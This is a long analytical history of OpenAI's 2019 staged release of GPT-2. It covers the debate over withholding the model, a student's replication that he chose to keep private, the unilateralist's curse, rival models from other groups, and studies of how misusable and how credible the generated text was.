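The interviews could seem to prove the critics right. If staff saw the decision as partly symbolic, that might suggest they did not believe GPT-2 was dangerous and that the talk of misuse was a pretext.

The inference doesn't hold as it stands. People hold fire drills because they take fires seriously, even though the building is not burning. Cameron gave both potential misuse and the wish to set an example as motives, and the second makes sense only for someone who expects later models to be more dangerous. OpenAI stated this motive openly, writing in the announcement that the field would eventually have to deal with publication norms and that it hoped its experiment would serve as a case study. It also volunteered that it might be wrong, which an insincere lab would have had little reason to do.

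A better criticism is that OpenAI put its reasons in a misleading order. The announcement opens with concern about malicious applications, and the remarks about an experiment in norms come near the end. A reader who stopped early would think that OpenAI considered GPT-2 itself too dangerous to publish. A practice run is also less useful if people believe the danger is real and then discover that it was not. One AI researcher whom Shevlane quotes, writing in 2020 about the field in general, warned that if researchers keep raising fears of human-level AI at each breakthrough, people will stop taking them seriously.

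Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the symbolism of the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He called GPT-2 a good "toy example" with real but limited consequences, and wrote that "while we're not talking about Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, researchers should not wait until then to ask such questions. He would have preferred a delay of some months if he had thought that lawmakers and researchers would use the time. But he thought a flat refusal to release the model had more emotional force than a promise to release it once the laws had improved, which would sound like a threat. By favoring the more dramatic gesture, he conceded part of what the critics suspected.

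People who worked on AI policy were more sympathetic than machine-learning researchers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people in policy circles reacted largely positively and appreciated the attempt to develop norms for potentially harmful research "even if this particular work was not especially risky". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review later that year that he applauded the intention but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted.

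Some people in the effective altruism movement, which funds and debates much of the work on AI risk, had a similar view. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review feature on OpenAI?*, a forum thread about a 2020 profile of the lab, one commenter agreed with delaying GPT-2's release but felt that many of OpenAI's press releases were hype. The commenter added that people would expect a lab called OpenAI to be open, and that most would not know the Charter had said otherwise.

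### The cost to open research

Other objections did not depend on OpenAI's motives. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, told a panel that the decision was counterproductive. According to VentureBeat, she argued that it hurt students and academics with few resources but would do little to stop malicious groups, who could reproduce the model from the paper and other public work.

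Howard estimated that training GPT-2 would cost about $100,000. He assumed it would take ten times the computing power of its predecessor, which had occupied eight graphics processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so renting ten for a month would cost roughly $50,000. Howard doubled this to allow for trial and error. A foreign government that wanted to influence an election could easily afford $100,000, but a student could not. Shevlane later put the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000, which more groups could afford, though most individuals still could not.

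The fullest case for publishing GPT-2 came from Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient and a researcher at Stanford, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them protects no one, but that a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew how easily photographs could be faked. Photoshop later gave schoolchildren the same ability and did relatively little harm, because everyone knows about it. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

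He also thought the samples were too incoherent to misuse directly. In the unicorn story, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. But he had linked to the wrong page of unselected outputs. After Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, corrected him, he acknowledged that the actual unselected outputs were much closer in quality to the ones OpenAI had picked out.

Zelikman replied to the Photoshop comparison that people mostly use pictures to support what they have already said in words. If text became suspect, they would have less to rely on. He was especially worried about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When someone flooded the American telecommunications regulator with comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording exposed the campaign. GPT-2 could produce endless differently worded comments. Websites might respond by verifying every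 user, but then people would lose their anonymity. Or users might trust only those they already knew, which would deepen echo chambers and make open forums unworkable.

Zhang's argument has a further difficulty. On his account, knowing that machines can write convincing text protects people, and OpenAI could spread that knowledge without releasing the weights. Zhang answered that only specialists read the lab's research blog, while tools built on open code reach the general public. But the decision to withhold GPT-2 put the model in newspapers around the world. The alarming coverage that researchers resented was also a quick way to make the public more sceptical.

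Zhang's points about science are harder to answer. Researchers check and extend each other's results by running each other's code, and OpenAI was influential enough that other labs might copy its secrecy. He wrote that no AI lab had previously refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. EFF also worried that other labs would follow OpenAI. Google had published BERT less than six months earlier, and it had already led to a lot of further research. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their data and code private, and EFF argued that a culture of openness is one of the few pressures on them to share. If safety became an acceptable excuse for secrecy, the field might come to look like "an arms race between corporate giants". Some of the AI-risk critics, by contrast, had warned that openness would intensify a race.

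EFF also attacked OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It describes a practice in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the manufacturer, waits for a repair and then publishes the details. EFF objected that nobody could repair society's vulnerability to fake text, and that OpenAI had given no date for publication. Howard used the same comparison to defend a delay. In security, releasing an attack before anyone can prepare can cause enormous damage, and he was reluctant to make such releases normal in AI. The comparison supports a pause with a purpose and an end. Zhang himself was prepared to accept something close to this, and advised OpenAI to commit to a release date if it really thought the model dangerous.

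Howard was undecided about whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. Releasing it would bring malicious use sooner, but withholding it would leave the people affected with weaker defences and less understanding. "Frankly, I don't know," he wrote. EFF declined to say whether withholding the model was correct and focused on OpenAI's process. It wanted the lab to give academics full access and to consult a wider group before making such decisions. OpenAI had shown drafts of the announcement to several outsiders, including the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof, but this did not give them a share in the decision. OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Brundage said that they were not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones, and that the lab was considering giving vetted researchers access.

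Some of the researchers Shevlane interviewed rejected the idea that scientists should manage the effects of their work. A senior figure at a company lab, who thought knowledge was beneficial on balance, could not imagine a model that would do more harm than good. Shevlane objects that a trained model is also a usable machine, and that its makers usually understand little of what goes on inside it. A doctoral student in Canada assumed that everything he worked on would be "pretty harmful", but carried on because "If I don't do it, someone else would." OpenAI was asking people with such views to change their habits, but its announcement contained no new evidence that doing so would help.

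### What misuse had to do with uncontrolled AI

Every harm OpenAI listed was something a person would do with GPT-2: write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, or send spam. The AI-risk critics mainly feared systems that nobody could control, and Goodfellow had proposed malicious use explicitly as an alternative to that worry. OpenAI's stated reason for withholding the model therefore concerned a different problem from theirs.

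The journalist Karen Hao, who drew on interviews with more than 260 people for *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI, thinks the connection was closer inside the lab. She told Big Think that she came to see the episode as the first clash between OpenAI's "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and its "boomers", who expect it to bring great wealth. In her account, the doomers led the effort to withhold GPT-2 and wanted to advance quickly but release nothing, so that they would have time to make the model safe, which to them meant "making sure it doesn't kill everyone".

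This is a bolder claim than anything in Shevlane's interviews, where OpenAI's staff talked about elections and fake news. The two accounts are compatible if people with long-term fears saw misuse as a real but smaller problem they could practise on. Cameron's remark about norms that would matter in five years fits this reading, as does Sutskever's co-authorship of the announcement, given his 2016 email to Musk about becoming less open. But Hao is interpreting events some six years later, is sharply critical of both camps, and named nobody in the interview. Her account is good evidence that fear of uncontrolled AI played a part, but weaker evidence that it was the main reason.

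Withholding the weights did little to answer the critics' objections directly. It mostly restrained individuals and small groups who could not afford to train the model. The organisations most likely to build AGI carelessly, or to follow close behind the leader in the race that Bostrom described, had plenty of computing power and could train their own. OpenAI did publish the finding that such a rival could use, which was that a familiar design improved greatly with more data and computation. It also wrote that it expected further gains from continuing in the same direction. Howard praised the lab for showing what was possible, which from this point of view is a reason for concern.

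OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in the announcement, writing that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so basic to the field that nobody could control this research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". Hoffman and Bostrom's arguments seemed to imply a need to slow down, at least near the end of the race, but OpenAI did not propose it. It ended the section on its release strategy by inviting people who were excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for a job.

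The AI-risk critics valued the decision mainly as a rehearsal for later restraint. OpenAI had never before held back a major result because of what others might do with it, and it accepted the anger this caused in its own field. But such restraint depends on other developers taking part, and OpenAI could not stop anyone with the money and skill from training the same model and putting it online.

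## The student who copied GPT-2 and the argument that changed his mind

OpenAI had warned that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. Less than four months later, on 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own version of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. He published two posts that day, a long essay defending his plan to put the model online and a technical account called *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. In the technical account, he wrote that he would release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

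On 13 June Leahy announced that he would keep his copy of GPT-2 private. OpenAI later wrote in a footnote to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that he had changed his mind after talking to researchers. Shevlane interviewed Leahy and Buck Shlegeris, the researcher who persuaded him. Shlegeris's argument to Leahy is the clearest on record for why someone worried about AGI should support withholding GPT-2.

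### A copy made with borrowed chips

Leahy had taught himself machine learning and had never worked with a transformer, the type of neural network used in GPT-2. He estimated that the project took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need". He thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same with the necessary computing power.

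Google lent Leahy its AI chips for free through a programme for researchers. The first chips had too little memory, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff emailed to ask how he was finding the hardware. He mentioned that he would need a much larger cluster, and they gave him one. Leahy valued the computing at about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy later gave the same figure for OpenAI's own training run, based on 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour (quoted in Willison, 2026).

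Another student who used the programme told Shevlane that Google wanted papers that would show off its chips. OpenAI had hoped its release strategy would initially limit how many groups could publish a copy, but the cost of training did little to prevent copying if a rival company had a commercial reason to pay it.

Leahy had admired OpenAI, but he assumed it was now "hoarding information" out of greed. He also identified with hacker culture, and the secrecy attracted him. He said OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, and "it was much cooler to do something scary". Withholding the model therefore helped motivate him to copy it, although he thought the same mystique would put off established researchers. In his essay of about 11,000 words, he argued that a model like GPT-2 might push people to deal better with misinformation online, which resembled Hugh Zhang's case for publication. He asked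 readers to send him arguments against the plan and promised to drop it if they convinced him.

The copy turned out to be poor. In a short *Addendum* on 13 June, Leahy reported its perplexity on three standard tests:

| Test (lower is better) | Full GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText2) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| News text (Penn Treebank) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

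The copy did worse on LAMBADA than the record of 99 that GPT-2 had beaten. Leahy admitted to beginner's mistakes in his original evaluation, such as letting training and test data mix. He doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the 117-million-parameter model OpenAI had published in February, though he gave no scores for that model. But he believed that he had found the faults and could easily fix them, and that someone else could save computing time by starting from his weights.

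The student later held back only one set of weights, but he had already published his training code, instructions for building the dataset, and a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version.

### Clark argues from misuse

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he posted his essay, and by the next day he was talking over Skype with Jack Clark and two of GPT-2's creators, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had put in its announcement, including how Russia had spread disinformation on social media during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy found the staff respectful and came to take the dangers more seriously, but he still left the call inclined to release the model.

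Clark's argument depended on GPT-2 itself making propaganda worse. Someone could accept everything he said about Russia and still think that a government with paid writers gains little from a program whose text is inconsistent about how many horns a unicorn has. Many other people also contacted Leahy, including cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about pregnancy, and he thought most of them wanted him to publish. Rowan Zellers, who led a similar project at the University of Washington, argued that OpenAI's strategy looked bad if even an undergraduate could reproduce the model.

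### Shlegeris argues from norms

Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Leahy greatly admired. He told Shevlane that he opened their call by saying he "didn't think that the direct effects of releasing the model would be very bad". His argument, combined with Leahy's account of why it persuaded him, has four steps:

1. GPT-2 can do little harm. It makes it easier to generate "babbling text", which matters little next to the risks from much more powerful systems.
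2. Researchers will eventually build systems that are truly dangerous, and will need time to make them safe before anyone deploys them.
3. A lab is more likely to take that time if other researchers accept the delay than if they mock the lab or rush to release the same thing first.
4. Such expectations have to exist before the dangerous systems do, so researchers should support a lab that delays now, even if this particular delay is unnecessary.

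Leahy changed his mind immediately. He saw a small chance that GPT-2 would become a case study in how the field set its norms, and he did not want to be the "famous case" of the person who broke them first. He described the existing norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you" and thought he had been part of the problem.

In The Gradient, Zhang had called withholding GPT-2 "unnecessary for safety reasons", which was the point OpenAI's critics in machine learning most wanted to establish. Shlegeris more or less agreed, but he and Zhang drew different conclusions from it. Further proof that GPT-2 was harmless would not weaken Shlegeris's argument, and might strengthen it, because the best time to practice is when a failure would hurt nobody. Among its reasons, OpenAI had put misuse first and norms last, although some of its staff later called the decision partly symbolic.

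The argument also connects GPT-2 to the fear of a race, which OpenAI's list of misuses did not. Bostrom had worried that a leading lab with a rival close behind could not spend six months finishing a safety mechanism. Shlegeris saw the delay of GPT-2 as a small step towards a field in which a leading lab could take that time. He was speaking for himself and not for MIRI, but his view shows that at least one person in the AI-risk camp saw OpenAI's conduct as progress on the problem the camp cared about. He valued the delay as a precedent and did not think withholding these particular weights made anyone much safer.

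The third step is the weakest. Leahy himself wrote that both a researcher's career and a company's market share can depend on being first. Researchers can agree to stop ridiculing one another, but that doesn't help a company that loses customers while it waits. The leader also gains little if a rival respects the delay but keeps training its own system. The norm would have to include holding back when a competitor does, which is far more to ask of a company than respecting the competitor's decision.

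It is also unclear how much practice with GPT-2 would help a lab close to AGI. OpenAI had to decide whether to publish GPT-2's weights, but such a lab might never consider publishing its own. It would have to decide whether to run the system, sell access to it or keep making it stronger, and a habit of caution about publication might not extend to those decisions.

Leahy wanted researchers to respect one another's safety concerns even when the concerns turned out to be wrong. This would protect an honest lab that is unsure of its own model, but also, equally, a company that used safety as an excuse to keep a valuable product to itself. A week earlier, Leahy had suspected OpenAI of doing exactly that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked OpenAI for a proper risk assessment for much the same reason. A norm that gave labs time but obliged them to show their evidence by a fixed date would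 be harder to abuse.

### The most optimistic person decides

Leahy's plan was an example of a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had described three years earlier in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for the world, but their estimates of whether the action would do good or harm contain random errors. If each acts on their own estimate, the action happens as soon as one person thinks it is a good idea. The decision therefore falls to whoever is most optimistic, and the most optimistic estimate in a large group is likely to be too high.

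If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of the paper's examples, the action is moderately harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action is beneficial. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four people and about 82 per cent with ten, even though no individual is more reckless. AI researchers who read the same papers and talk to one another probably don't make independent mistakes, so the real effect of adding people would be smaller.

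Bostrom and colleagues proposed three remedies. People can pool their information and reasoning before anyone acts. They can require a higher estimated value before acting, on the assumption that anyone who is alone in wanting to go ahead has probably made a mistake. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value is above 0, but each member of a group of four should act only if it is above 1. Or they can defer to the group, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

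Leahy published his reasoning and invited criticism before doing anything irreversible. Afterwards he wrote that he still stood by most of his essay, but he kept the model private for the sake of the norm.

However, the theory does not clearly show that he should have held back. One of the paper's rules is a majority vote among those able to act, and most of the people who wrote to Leahy favoured publishing. These people were self-selected, and few of them could have trained the model, but it is hard to call Leahy an outlier if most of them agreed with him. And if GPT-2 was as harmless as Shlegeris thought, releasing it was not the kind of mistake the theory describes. The curse matters for Shlegeris's argument because a single optimist could do great damage with the later systems.

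The same arithmetic shows how fragile a norm of restraint is. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem also arises when any one person can spoil the result by not cooperating. If twenty groups can train a model and each has a 95 per cent chance of respecting a delay, the chance that all twenty do so is only about 36 per cent. Leahy held back, but that August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy and announced it in *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues).

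Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority, and a rule of conformity might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a later reply, makes this concession central to its case against the principle. Bostrom and his colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones. They add that earlier scholars deferred too much to authority, so some extra boldness helped them, whereas modern science rewards people for being original and first. Those rewards were part of the culture Leahy came from, where making something off limits made it more enticing.

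### Argument or status?

Later in June 2019, Ben Pace, who helped run the forum LessWrong, posted a summary of the episode there. He was delighted that the student, who thought OpenAI was wrong, had explained himself at length and listened to the replies instead of simply uploading the model. Pace accepted that the copy was too weak to matter, but he valued the process, which he thought could save the field from the unilateralist's curse when the stakes were real.

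One less impressed commenter thought Leahy had changed his mind because important people took him seriously, and that he would have released the model out of spite if strangers had made the same arguments with insults. The commenter also called the decision purely symbolic. In his view, Leahy must have been embarrassed to announce a historic achievement and then find that it did not work, and a principled essay about withholding it let him remain part of the story.

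Pace replied that an hour with friendly people from a famous lab had failed to change Leahy's mind, so attention alone could not explain the reversal. This point is reasonable but not conclusive. Leahy admired MIRI and had started out distrustful of OpenAI, so a call from Shlegeris may have meant more to him than a call from Clark. Leahy's own explanation is better evidence against the embarrassment theory. He agreed in a comment that his decision was "mostly symbolic", but said he had been tempted to release the copy when he discovered how weak it was, since most of the safety worries no longer applied. He withheld it as a sign of good faith, because someone would eventually make a copy that worked.

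He could have wanted respect and also found the argument from norms convincing. But even if it did convince him, he already took MIRI's concerns seriously, so the episode is little evidence of whether the argument would persuade a researcher who thought such fears were science fiction.

Another participant objected that a cooperative person in Leahy's position would have written to OpenAI privately and waited a few days before issuing a public ultimatum. Pace doubted this would have worked, and Shlegeris confirmed to him that he would not have called Leahy without the public post. That supports Pace's account, but it also means Leahy got the conversation by threatening to publish. More people may make such threats if the field rewards them with attention from leading researchers.

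### Practising on a harmless model

Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought in 2019 that a staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy, but that it might be useful as a precedent. A field that has never delayed a release has no procedures for doing so, and nobody in it knows how colleagues will react. The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers some experience of both at almost no risk to the public. Whether the precedent was worth setting also depends partly on how it affected people's trust in later warnings.

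People may remember GPT-2 as a false alarm and forget the lesson. Looking back in a 2024 essay that Willison (2024) quotes, Clark compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Shlegeris's argument requires researchers to act early, which makes mistakes about timing likely. But he never claimed that GPT-2 was dangerous, so he lost no credibility when it proved not to be. OpenAI risked much more by publicly warning about malicious applications. A lab that openly says it is practising can stay credible for when it needs to raise a real alarm, though journalists and lawmakers may pay less attention to the practice.

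A harmless case is also a poor test of whether people will show restraint when they have a lot to lose. Leahy gave up the chance to publish a faulty model, but a company with a working system, investors and a rival close behind would have to give up much more.

In April 2026, Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff including Clark, drew comparison with GPT-2 when it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, one of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Two months later, when Anthropic released a version with added safeguards, the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, cited GPT-2 as proof that some of the same people had been repeating the trick of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

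Marcus's pattern does not distinguish a trick from a sincere delay, because a lab that holds back its model until it has better safeguards would follow the same sequence. But his reaction shows that GPT-2 had given sceptics a ready reason to dismiss a warning about a far more capable system. Willison shared some of the suspicion, remarking that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he expected that Anthropic's caution was justified. The Decoder also distinguished the two cases, noting that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, had published concrete findings to support its decision.

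## What nine months of staged release achieved

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, almost nine months after announcing that it would withhold the model. By then other researchers had published three models of similar size that anyone could download. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, issued in August and updated in November, OpenAI added two aims to those it had announced in February. It wanted to learn from each smaller model before releasing the next, and to give the public time to become a little less trusting of what it reads.

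### The timetable

| 2019 | OpenAI's release | Similar models from other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters (originally stated as 117 million) | |
| May | 355 million (originally 345 million) | Grover: smaller versions public, the 1.5-billion version only for researchers who applied |
| 20 August | 774 million (originally 762 million) | OpenGPT-2, 22 August: 1.5 billion, public |
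| September | | CTRL: 1.6 billion, public. Grover's 1.5-billion version also becomes public |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | |

Some sources list the smallest model at 117 million parameters and others list the same model at 124 million, because OpenAI's original counts were wrong "due to an error", as it later explained in its code repository. In May, OpenAI also published a simple detector, a collection of text generated by all four models, and a portion of their training data. Its timeline of releases does not include the full training dataset.

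The first model closely related to GPT-2 came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) described Grover, which they designed to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles, together with each article's headline, date, authors and website. This let users request a story with a particular headline in the style of a particular newspaper, which was hard to do with GPT-2. The largest version took two weeks to train.

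Like OpenAI, Grover's makers kept the largest version of their model from the public. They sent it to researchers who asked, and by July over 30 teams had it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he vetted applicants by searching their names on Google. He said he would have been happy to publish everything, but did not want to "rub people the wrong way". His team did publish its training code, which went further than OpenAI had.

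That code soon helped two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, make OpenGPT-2. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that the students adapted Grover's code to train a model like GPT-2, and that neither had worked on language models before. The Grover team had held back its own largest model, partly out of consideration for OpenAI, but its code enabled the students to publish a large model of their own. According to Shevlane, OpenGPT-2 generally scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million version. OpenGPT-2 appeared two days after OpenAI had written that nobody had yet released a model of that size.

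Salesforce, a business software company, published its model CTRL in September. Users can steer its text with "control codes", for example to make it read like a post in Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Some researchers had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because it was so hard to control, and CTRL removed much of that difficulty. Salesforce's researchers argued in *CTRL* (2019) that scientists' self-imposed moratoriums had historically been a poor way to govern technologies with so many uses. Instead of delaying, they asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other groups, to review the release beforehand. They also tried to imagine how people might misuse the model, and attached a code of conduct that they admitted had no legal force.

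### How long the delay lasted

Shevlane estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full GPT-2. OpenGPT-2 came out a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement, and CTRL came out the month after that. The lower figure presumably allows for Grover, which someone with a plausible name and email address might have obtained that summer. For roughly the last eleven weeks of the staged release, OpenAI was withholding a model even though equivalents were already public. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

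The estimate applies only to people who needed someone else to train the model for them. The others faced a cost, and it was not high:

| Project | Cost of computing |
|---|---|
| One training run of OpenGPT-2, at cloud prices | About $50,000 |
| Largest Grover model | $35,000 |
| A slow, frugal copy of GPT-2, by Gokaslan's estimate | Under $10,000 |
| The whole Brown project, including failed experiments | $500,000, donated |

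The Grover figure comes from Zellers's essay in The Gradient, *Why We Released Grover*, and the last two come from Gokaslan's interview with Shevlane. The half-million dollars is a misleading measure of how hard the replication was, because the students trained ten versions and the first was the best. They had called their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", and they deleted the figure after a commenter asked who had $500,000 to spare. Gokaslan thought that anyone willing to wait more than a month could replicate the model for under $10,000, and that this made GPT-2 a poor candidate for staged release.

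Google donated the computing to the Brown students, as it had to Connor Leahy, and both Grover's makers and Salesforce thanked the company's chip team. Gokaslan said Google's motive was commercial. Programmers have to write a large model's training code to suit a particular kind of chip, and in early 2019 it was much easier to train something like GPT-2 on Google's chips than on NVIDIA's. Each published model was an advertisement for those chips, and companies that wanted to build on the work would have to rent them from Google. But Google's staff asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about the company handing out dangerous computing power.

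NVIDIA responded in August with Megatron, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, and published the code for training it on NVIDIA chips. Gokaslan said a high-school student with this code and enough money could train a GPT-2. Like Google, NVIDIA had a reason to want more such models.

Computing also gets cheaper over time. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 Andrej Karpathy's software could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20.

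### Who waited for OpenAI, and why

Several companies did limit what they released. Hugging Face, which made a chatbot at the time, trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after February and announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, published only a model the size of OpenAI's second smallest. NVIDIA kept the weights of Megatron private. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters for a June paper on detecting machine-written text and did not release the model either.

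Few of these companies seem to have been persuaded that GPT-2 was dangerous. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed from, and that they expected OpenAI to release its own soon anyway. AI21 said publicly that people were overemphasising the risk of fake news, but that it would follow OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, according to Cameron, Shevlane's senior source at OpenAI. Cameron thought OpenAI had talked about misuse so much that other companies now had to take it into account.

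AI21 complied despite disagreeing about the risk. Such compliance is weaker than agreement, though it may be more useful, because a norm that works only when everybody shares a view of the risk would fail when people disagree. But these companies sacrificed very little. None is known to have given up an important product, and all could expect the wait to be short.

Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to hold back than universities did because they can stop their staff from publishing, and because they employ lawyers, policy teams and press officers who worry about risky releases. University departments have little power to block a researcher's paper. A large machine-learning conference in 2020 accepted over a thousand papers from nearly 500 organisations, so a norm that depends on all of them complying is fragile. Salesforce doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had the same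 kind of hierarchy as other companies and published anyway.

OpenAI knew little about who was cooperating. In August it wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and concluded that "coordination is difficult, but possible". But it admitted that it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation, or how to discuss unreleased work. In November it reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that it had been largely unable to find out how far other replications had got. The Grover team, the Brown students and Salesforce all made their first releases without consulting OpenAI's policy staff. The students had emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's creators but received no answer.

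Companies could also compare their policies through the Partnership on AI. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI, where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. They did not agree, though one manager from a major lab left keen to explore adding such a check. In June the two organisations began a project on publication norms, and OpenAI counted Salesforce's review of CTRL as an early trial of it. The practice of consulting outsiders before publishing had started to spread, but the outside review of CTRL ended in a release that undercut OpenAI's own delay.

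### What OpenAI learned about misuse

In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public websites and anonymous forums where people organise hate campaigns or spread disinformation. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and no sign that the people involved had the skill to go further. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, which had died down by mid-May. This suggests that warning about misuse attracted some of the interest in it.

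How reassuring it is to find no misuse depends on who might have been misusing the model. If monitoring would reveal a misuse project with probability *d*, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that such a project exists by 1 − *d*. For example, if monitoring forums would expose 80 per cent of amateur projects but only 5 per cent of government ones, finding nothing cuts the odds of an amateur project by 80 per cent and the odds of a government project by 5 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, writing that well-resourced groups were the most likely to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

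A second difficulty is that until late August, almost nobody outside OpenAI could use a model as good as the full GPT-2. The absence of misuse up to that point is equally consistent with the model being harmless and with the decision to withhold it having worked. The fairest test began with the release of OpenGPT-2, less than three months before OpenAI's final report.

Outside partners studied how GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained separate versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, then had each version complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The results quickly took on the vocabulary and arguments of each ideology, with occasional lapses, such as a passage from the white supremacist version that called for the destruction of Christianity before returning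 to attacks on Islam. This shows that an extremist group could produce such propaganda, but not that any group wanted to, or that it would persuade anyone.

### How convincing the text was

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In one early test, for which a person chose the best samples, 72 per cent of readers found the articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, OpenAI reported in August. Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover, found that people rated articles from known propaganda websites as more trustworthy when Grover rewrote them, with the average rating rising from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

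Kreps and McCain then repeated their work without human selection. They used 300 stories from each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of an article about a North Korean cargo ship. Software removed stray advertisements and similar debris. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated it for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10:

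| Model | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

One reader complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But many readers explained errors away, and none of the 600 wrote that they thought a machine had written the text. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small gain as a reason to release the last and largest one.

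That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it makes each step of a staged release easier to justify than the whole. The bigger jump in credibility was from 355 million to 774 million parameters. OpenAI had already taken that step in August, in the same post where it said that research on persuasion made it more cautious. The surveys also measured only whether people found a story credible, and on a single subject. Nobody tested whether it changed what they believed about North Korea or how they would vote.

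### Whether defenders needed the model

The most serious charge against OpenAI was that it had hurt the people trying to detect fake text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. The main evidence was Grover, a text generator that Zellers and colleagues found could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92 per cent accuracy, while the best other detectors managed 73 per cent. Zellers concluded that researchers need strong generators to build strong defences, and that a serious propagandist would train a bigger model anyway.

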